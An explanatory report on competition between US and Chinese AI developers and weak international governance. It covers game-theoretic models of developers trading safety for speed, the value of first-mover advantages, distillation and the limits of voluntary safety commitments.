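# Races between AI developers and weak international governance: how each can feed the other

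## The race, the rules and the claim that each worsens the other

An AI race is a competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence in which finishing first brings greater rewards than finishing second, so each competitor has reason to speed up when another does. International AI governance is the set of treaties, agreements and shared pledges that limit what those competitors may build or release. Many researchers argue that a fast race and weak governance make each other worse. Racing makes companies and governments less willing to accept limits. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, writes that competition between the United States and China "has brought discussions on global AI governance to a standstill". In turn, where limits are missing, whoever slows down alone risks falling behind.

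### The competitors

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, are harder to list in China than in the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, narrows the American contest at the frontier to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. He counts dozens of capable companies in China. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) tend to be the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families, and newcomers come from unexpected industries. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had a model in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of June 2026. The Chinese companies compete with one another about as hard as they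 compete with the American ones.

American AI developers lead Chinese ones by roughly half a year. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind and American computing power at about 16 times China's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a lag of six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work so closely. The gap may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of nine months. It also gives late-November 2026 scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index that combines many tests.

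Private firms make most of the important decisions, but the US and Chinese governments back them in the hope of economic and military advantage. The US also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

It is less clear whether the United States and China are running the same race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on things other than raw capability, partly because of industry constraints and partly because Beijing's policy has other priorities. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is yet racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), though they think it might start if Americans keep insisting that it already has. Experts do not share a definition of "race" either. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*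 (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lets each contributor use the word differently and points to an article that distinguishes five races between the United States and China alone.

### Two races, and what ties them together

Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, while states compete for power. This difference matters for governance because a government can impose one law on every company in its territory, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues argue that regulation can sometimes stop races to the bottom in general, but that this is much harder outside the borders of a single state.

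The two races are harder to deal with because they are connected. They are connected for several reasons, the most visible being that the foreign rival is used as an argument against domestic rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, since beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the fear of losing to China could become a permanent case against regulating speed, regardless of the results of capability tests.

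Governments treat the companies' lead as a national asset. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, calls a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Companies also help shape what governments fear. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the story of a US–China race comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in lighter rules.

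The American and Chinese races also have a less obvious technical link. Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. If that is right, the speed of the race among American companies partly sets the speed of the race among Chinese ones, and a delay by developers in San Francisco would also delay those in Hangzhou.

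### Why a cautious developer might still hurry

First-mover advantage is what the first company or state to reach a capability gains over the second. For a company it may be a year of extra sales, while some writers think a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Competition can exist without a first-mover advantage, but it is not a race in the sense used here.

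Haste also creates danger, and the hazard externality is the part of that danger that falls on others and that the hurrying developer therefore ignores. Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping a month of safety tests is worth $1 billion to a company and adds one chance in a thousand of an accident costing $5 trillion. The expected damage is $5 billion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, say $200 billion, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. The other $4.8 billion is the hazard externality. A company that considers only its own finances skips the tests and expects to gain $800 million, while the world as a whole has an expected loss of $4 billion.

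If *g* is the gain from skipping, *p* the added chance of an accident, *L* the total loss and *c* the company's own share of that loss, the company skips when *g* > *pc*, though skipping is worthwhile overall only when *g* > *pL*. The externality is *p*(*L* − *c*). It exists even without a rival, but a rival raises *g* because a month's delay may now mean second place.

With two developers, each one's best choice can depend on the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both test and 2 if both skip testing. If only one skips, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. When both skip, a company that went back to testing alone would drop from 2 to 1, so both skipping is a Nash equilibrium, even though both companies would earn more if both tested. A common rule, meaning a limit that binds every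 competitor at once, could get them both to test.

The outcome depends heavily on the payoffs. If customers punish the only company to skip testing, so that it earns 2.5 instead of 4, both companies testing also becomes an equilibrium. The problem is then trust, since each company tests if it expects the other to.

### What makes a rule weak

In this report, "weak governance" means rules that leave out important competitors, cannot be checked, or carry no real penalty. The definition is narrow so that the term doesn't cover every rule someone finds too mild. Each weakness can be measured to some extent, using the share of frontier developers that a rule binds, the facts an outsider can confirm without taking a developer's word, and the expected penalty for a breach compared with the gain from it.

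The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies pledged, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. That promise would matter a great deal if companies kept it, so the commitments are a good test case for the claim that the race and weak governance worsen each other.

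The commitments do best on coverage. Companies from the United States, China and the Middle East signed, including Zhipu, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further signatories in February 2025. Still, sixteen companies worldwide is a small number compared with the dozens that Gul counts in China alone. The list also goes out of date quickly. Gul dates Meituan's entry into the field to June 2026, well over a year after the February update.

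Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety policy, but it is harder to check whether the company has "sufficiently" reduced a risk, because outsiders often cannot examine its models before release. At the Bletchley summit, which preceded Seoul, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report of April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI safety institute that access. Chatham House finds that regulators mostly lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models themselves and rely on what developers report or choose to show.

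The pledge is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but not a fine. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report for the summit, welcomed the pledge but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

Making rules legally binding would not fix this on its own. In the same month, the Council of Europe adopted a binding AI convention, the first of its kind according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention aims to make AI use respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a developer could meet that aim in full without slowing the training of its next model.

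### The argument, premise by premise

The argument is older than most of the present competitors. In 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled AI teams that trade safety for speed. The argument became a policy dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called in an open letter for a pause in training the largest models. The standard reply was that China would not pause.

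Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned that reply into a strategy in June 2024, arguing that the United States should race ahead and then use part of its lead to work on safety. Later that year a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". By September 2026 Amodei was asking for a slower pace, but only as far as the American lead allowed. The American and Chinese governments had also agreed by then to hold talks, which were due to begin by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

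People on both sides of this dispute tend to use only the parts of the argument that suit them. In full it runs:

1. Competitors believe that being first pays.
2. Caution costs speed.
3. Much of the harm from haste falls on others.
4. Racing weakens rules.
5. Weak rules intensify racing.

A disturbance to either the race or the rules therefore grows. For example, a Chinese developer might release a model that is better than anyone expected. American companies would bring their own releases forward, Congress would drop a testing bill for fear of losing the lead, the next American models would come out with less testing, and Chinese companies would hurry in reply. The cycle could equally begin with the rules, for instance if a treaty negotiation collapsed. Premises 4 and 5 complete the cycle. The other three explain why a competitor would not just stop, and why anyone outside the race should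 care.

Premise 1 is about belief, and a mistaken belief in a prize can drive a race just as a correct one can. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and 80,000 Hours quote his former AI adviser David Sacks as saying of the American lead that "every month counts". Actions would be stronger evidence against the premise than speeches, for example if a government sold its rival chips that the rival lacked, or if companies gave up the frontier to make cheaper products. Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues read as a sign that the American government has not raced consistently.

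Caution slows a developer down if testing takes time and computing power that would otherwise go into the next model. Miles Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says that commercial developers already cut corners for this reason. Release records could disprove his claim. Premise 2 fails if the developers that test longest also ship first, or if buyers pay enough extra for reliability to cover the cost of testing. It is also much weaker if a delay by the leading developers delays their followers too, since only relative speed matters in a race.

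Courts, insurers or customers could in principle make developers pay for nearly all the harm they cause, which would make premise 3 false. Legal settlements and insurance premiums on the scale of the danger would be evidence of this. A catastrophe that also ruins the developer would not refute the premise, because the developer would take into account its own ruin but not everyone else's.

Premise 4 is the most likely to mistake one cause for another, because international rules on AI might be weak even without a race. Chatham House, which blames the race, also lists the American withdrawal from international bodies, regulators short of staff and money, and falling trust in scientific institutions. One way to separate these causes is to compare what the same institutions did when competition was milder and when it was fiercer. If rules loosened no faster after a rival's advance than before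 it, that would count against the premise. The premise would also fail if competition pushed rivals into agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think competition can do this. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, with standards that keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and argue that firms would have commercial reasons to join.

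Premise 5 would be weaker if developers raced just as hard under strict common rules, or slowed down without them. ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown without common rules is possible. Because Chinese companies draw so much on American work, the United States could regulate its own developers and probably keep its lead, and it might not need an agreement with Beijing to do so. If so, the lack of an international rule justifies less haste than people in Washington suppose.

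The political scientist Sarah Kreps raises an objection that is compatible with all five premises. In her view, the danger between states comes from a long period of uncertainty about what a rival can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. Her objection, if correct, would change how much anyone should worry about the circle, but it would not show that the circle doesn't exist.

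The conclusion can also be false even if every premise is true, because the effects may be too small to build on each other or something may counteract them. Chatham House suggests that lasting governance may arrive only after a crisis, when doing nothing becomes politically harder than coordinating. That would be a balancing feedback, an effect that counteracts a disturbance. Finding out which effect is stronger would require following a single shock, such as DeepSeek's January 2025 release, to see whether it loosened any rules, whether companies sped up as a result, and whether the second round of effects was larger or smaller than the first.

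## How competition leads developers to accept more danger

Competition can lead a developer to accept a danger that it would refuse if it had no rivals. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models in which each developer weighs its chance of winning against the chance of a catastrophe. The models are useful mainly for finding which conditions make a race more dangerous and for checking how much the result depends on the assumption that caution slows a developer down. The numbers they produce are not forecasts.

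### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes one of the simplest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids a catastrophe with probability *s*.

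A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if any team causes a catastrophe. Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's safe win. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose that all capabilities are public and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a known lead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − lead. Overtaking would therefore give the runner-up an expected payoff of just under *s* − lead. Staying behind would give it (1 − *e*)*s*, since it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI turns out to be safe. So the runner-up stays behind if

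(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − lead

which simplifies to *s* ≤ lead/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = lead/*e*, or *s* = 1 if lead/*e* is more than 1. This agrees with the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is only 0.25, so the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3, compared with 0.1 for staying behind. The runner-up would therefore overtake, and the leader would cut its own safety in response. The cuts would continue until the leader reached 0.25, where the runner-up expects a payoff of 0.05 whether it overtakes or stays behind. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can stop at 0.5.

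Both teams would gain from an agreement to take full precautions. With enmity at 0.8, the leader would still win, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1, while the runner-up's would rise from 0.05 to 0.2. But the runner-up could break the agreement by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. It would then win, with an expected payoff of almost 0.8. So the agreement needs some way of catching or punishing cheats.

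Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead. In the model, this is true if enmity is 1. With any lower enmity, the leader can slow down by more than its lead, because the runner-up would rather come second than take reckless risks to win.

Anything that makes losing less bad has the same effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by developers to donate part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If companies valued the donations as much as their own profits, a pledge of half the profits would cut effective enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 and double the leader's safety in the example above. Companies would probably value the donations less, so the effect would be smaller.

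To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than skimping on precautions, which makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. With enmity at 1, μ at 2 and capabilities public, their formula gives an average catastrophe risk of 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five.

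However, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

### Whether rivals should know how close they are

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. In the two-team race with enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the risk is zero if teams do not know even their own capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if everything is public. Complete ignorance is always safest in their model, but public knowledge is not always the most dangerous, an exception the paper's abstract omits. When enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent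 if each team knows only its own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, correct the result in a more important way. In the Armstrong model the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let a competitor's chance of winning rise gradually with the gap between the two scores, at a rate that depends on the race's decisiveness, *m*:

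probability of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × gap))

A gap of 0.2 gives the better competitor a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6, and 98 percent when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the Armstrong model, including the formula lead/*e*.

Learning a rival's capability can then make competitors more careful or less careful, depending on how close they are. If they discover a wide gap, they race less hard, since the one behind has little chance of catching up and the one ahead can be careful without much risk of losing its lead. They cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. Their article is about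 two states racing for a military technology, but *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an AI-focused version of the same work, reaches the same result for competitors in general.

It is hard to tell which side of this threshold AI is on, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. They expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier models mostly fit that description, which suggests that publishing test scores leads the closest competitors to take more risks, on balance. The United States and China are some months apart, so publishing scores could either raise or lower the risks they take.

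Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. If the loser's precautions matter too, each side benefits from the other's precautions and has less reason to take its own. When neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.8 and both sides' precautions count equally, each chooses up to 40 percent less safety than it would if only the winner's precautions counted. AI development is probably closer to the case where both sides' precautions matter, since companies in second and third place also release their models.

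### When the danger itself slows a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe, however severe, would not make AI companies slow down. If the catastrophe would hit a company no matter who finishes first, fearing it gives the company no reason to let a rival go ahead. This argument is convincing only where one company's restraint does little to prevent the catastrophe.

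Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race in which restraint helps. Two companies choose their speed from moment to moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. A catastrophe becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Racing is the only equilibrium if the risk is low. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading company does better to pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

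Secrecy has a different effect here than in the Armstrong model, where teams make a single choice and may take fewer risks if they don't know how their rivals are doing. Because these companies can react to each other, one that hides its progress can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds a similar pattern among teams that copy whatever has worked well for others instead of calculating. An unsafe team works faster than a safe one, say 1.5 times as fast, but with probability *p* a setback wipes out its winnings. Suppose the race is short and the final prize is much larger than what teams earn along the way. Two unsafe teams get the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones and keep it with probability 1 − *p*, so they earn less per unit of time when 1.5(1 − *p*) is below 1, or when *p*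 is above 33 percent. However, an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize unless it suffers a setback, so unsafe work still spreads as long as *p* is below 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, teams end up unsafe even though they would all be better off safe.

When the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, Han and colleagues consider unsafe development the better outcome and warn that regulation could do harm. But their measure of welfare counts only the teams in the race. If the setback were a catastrophe that also harmed everyone else, a 30 percent chance of it would hardly be acceptable just because the developers benefited. Their result for low risks therefore applies to failures whose harm stays within the industry.

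In both models, developers hold back when the danger is extreme and race when it is serious but less than extreme. They respond to the danger they perceive, so a developer that underestimates it will race in conditions where a better-informed one would hold back.

### How much of the hurry comes from competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much competition speeds developers up. His preprint considers three developers during a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all three.

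Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer accepts the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. Under a common rule that sets one speed for all three developers, they accept an extra month if it removes at least 0.25 percent. A racing developer accepts it only if it removes about 8.3 percent. That higher hurdle has three parts:

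- Discounting adds 0.25 percent, because money that comes later is worth less.
- The hazard externality adds 0.5 percent. A developer's speed endangers the stakes of all three, but it counts only its own third of the loss, so it demands three times as large a cut in the hazard before it will wait.
- The contest for the prize adds 7.5 percent. Half of the industry's eventual value goes to one winner, and each month of head start improves a developer's odds. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent instead of 33 percent.

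Gan's model of the hazard externality includes only losses to developers. Even so, its outcomes differ greatly depending on whether developers race or follow a common rule.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
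| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 69-month figure depends on the model's assumption that computing power doubles every six months, which lets developers finish even if they spend almost none of it on capability research. It is hard to imagine a real industry agreeing to spend so little. A shared rule that delays the finish by at most a year is more realistic, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe much less.

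These figures come from an illustrative calibration in a single preprint. Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research. The model's result of 69 months depends on these inputs.

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each developer must first count all of the hazard that its own research causes, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the causes multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard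 is three times as willing to run risks for any reason, including the prize. When Gan lowers the assumed risk from 75 to 25 percent, the contest's average share drops to 44 percent, and developers' failure to count all of the hazard becomes the larger cause.

A deeper problem is that Gan inferred the strength of the contest instead of observing it, setting it at whatever level would explain why developers spend half of their computing power on research despite such a high risk. They might instead do so because they think the risk is low, and the model cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. In his own model, if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would lead developers to spend more than half of their computing power on research even without any prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of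 5 to 10 percent, though he argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates.

### Does safety really cost speed?

In all of these models, a developer that wants to be safer has to go slower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that real companies face this tradeoff too, because they risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing.

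But buyers also want safe products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety.

A safe developer can earn more than a faster, unsafe rival if customers are likely to discover who has been cutting corners. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, extend the model by Han and colleagues and assume that customers reject a product once they learn that its developer ignored safety. In one setting, where the market is worth 4 in each round, safety costs 1 and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the safe developer earns more per round if the chance of discovery is above 37.5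 percent. This matters most in a long race, where everyday sales count for more than the final prize. In a short race, the prize is so large that losing some sales makes little difference.

Customers have much less reason to pay for precautions that protect other people than for those that protect themselves. A business that gets unreliable answers from a model can switch to another developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the example of intimate images that AI generates without the subject's consent, which harm the victim rather than the customer. Loss of control over AI would harm customers too, but no single customer's purchase would do much to prevent it, so each would rather leave the expense to others.

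A small change to the Armstrong model shows how paying customers could reduce the risk. Suppose that customers demand a safety level of 0.5, so that only safety beyond 0.5 slows a team down. The runner-up then gains nothing by dropping below 0.5. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader can hold its safety at 0.7, and the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent instead of 75 percent. The teams still compete by cutting precautions, but only those that customers do not demand. This result requires that the safety customers want also prevents catastrophes. If it only makes the product more reliable, the risk stays at 75 percent.

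Better safety methods can also encourage developers to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same pace. Instead they speed up, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction and leaves the risk at 66 percent.

Safety precautions take time to invent, even those that cost nothing to apply. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use the AI systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. Less safety research is then done before each new level arrives. This hurts even a company that never skips a test, because the research it would have relied on does not exist yet.

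## How much there is to gain from being first

In mathematical models of AI races, including Gan's, the size of the prize is usually an assumption. Its real size depends on what the winner gets and how long the winner can keep it.

### Four different prizes

The White House's 2025 AI plan claimed that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economically and militarily. Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject both the plan and its premise of a race in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Their objections are stronger for some of the supposed benefits of being first than for others.

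A lead in market share lasts if customers find it hard to leave. Social networks keep their users this way, since people want to be on the network their friends already use. Arbel and Tokson see few such network effects in AI. Customers switch between models for cost and convenience, and many prefer a cheaper or faster model to the most capable one. A leader might still stay ahead by raising more money and buying more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that developers fund most of their spending with outside investment instead of revenue. A company can therefore benefit from looking like the leader long before its sales reflect it.

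Influence over standards can outlast the lead that produced it. Once companies in many countries have built products around one country's models, they would have to rebuild those products to switch. But this influence goes to whoever has the most users, even if their model isn't the best. A Chinese developer that gives away a model six months behind the frontier could win more users than an American one that charges for the best model.

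Arbel and Tokson accept that some military and industrial leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making equipment. Those leads rested on factories, enormous investment and know-how that is hard to write down. AI software is much less protected in these ways, although the chips it runs on are well protected. Better software may also not be enough to win wars. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt, based on the history of earlier technologies, that AI will quickly bring military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones.

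A decisive strategic advantage is different because whoever had it could stop everyone else from catching up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a lead sufficient for "complete world domination". It is also the only prize that would end the race. Arbel and Tokson argue that a state could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They want politicians who mean this by "winning" to say so openly.

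### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 tests into one index and tracks which AI model ranks first. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

However, the next model on top often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor o1 for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any improvement as a change of leader, even if it is smaller than the margin of error. Because Epoch dates each lead from a model's release, a company with a better unreleased model is further ahead than the index shows. First place does move between companies, though. In September 2026, a separate index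 run by Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

An American company that takes first place can expect to lose it within months, but the United States has kept a small lead over China for years. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

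Epoch AI reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It had earlier estimated three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, so leads seem to last longer in at least one skill with obvious military uses.

A lead of four to seven months is long enough to win customers but probably too short for most military purposes, because a rival would have its own version of the new model before the leader could build many weapons around it.

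### Why followers stay close

Arbel and Tokson's explanation is that AI knowledge spreads from one developer to another. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

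When a company releases a model, it shows competitors what to aim for, even if it keeps its methods secret. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, which came out in September 2024, but the release showed that letting a model reason at length before answering worked on a large scale. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Distillation is a more direct route. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but there are other signs of copying. For example, DeepSeek's V3 model has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT.

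States could also steal a model. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three.

Leaks like these create the slipstream that ChinaTalk describes. They help explain why the gap stays small, but not who is in front. A follower that learns from the leader's models has to wait for their release, so it can't get ahead by copying alone. OpenAI, for example, overtook Google by doing more with Google's idea than Google had.

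### Whether a small lead could grow

Leaks would matter less if AI greatly accelerated AI research. Whoever had the best model could then improve it fastest, and a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. This possibility is one of the main arguments for racing.

Developers already report large gains. Anthropic estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its 2026 models, increases productivity roughly fourfold. It also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which tests AI models, gave lower estimates of their own gains, at 1.4 to 2 times.

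Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these figures, find the productivity estimates hard to interpret. The other figures are not much better evidence. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures how much the company uses its models, which may be very different from how much it benefits from them.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating even if developers stopped adding researchers and computing power. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same capability. In recent years, efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled annually. This suggests that to keep progress at the same pace, research effort must double every time efficiency does.

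Could better AI supply that extra effort? Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. To double research effort, each of those points must raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents arrived, so 4.5 points multiply productivity by only about 1.5. In their formula, the strength of the feedback is

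return to research × productivity gain per point × 6.5

where 6.5 converts efficiency into points on the index. With a return to research of 1, this comes to about 0.6, and self-sustaining acceleration requires more than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent may not be below the threshold. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the threshold drops from 15 percent to about 7 percent. They also think the productivity gain per point has been rising. However, the 9 percent is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which may be too high.

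Their model includes no rivals, but adding one shows how acceleration would affect a lead. Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader, seven months later. If progress became four times as fast, those seven months would bring as much progress as 28 months do now. The leader would still be seven months ahead, but its lead in capability would be far larger. It could also keep its best models in-house, which would prevent rivals from distilling them, though not from stealing them. Arbel and Tokson instead expect diminishing returns, in which case the capability gap would shrink once the follower's AI also began to improve itself.

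Any acceleration might also be brief. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half, and progress would then depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a growth spurt. They add that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. A developer whose lead was of that kind would gain few customers or weapons from it.

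### Is a decisive lead worth racing for?

*Against racing to AGI* argues that states overestimate what they would gain from being first. Supporters of racing seem to assume that, above some level of capability, AI would let a state dominate anyone with weaker AI, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of the gap may matter more. For example, AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. A state that was falling far behind could also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres before the leader was able to dominate it. Very fast self-improvement might not help the leader either, because it would make losing control of the AI more likely, and a state that lost control of its AI would have no advantage over its rivals.

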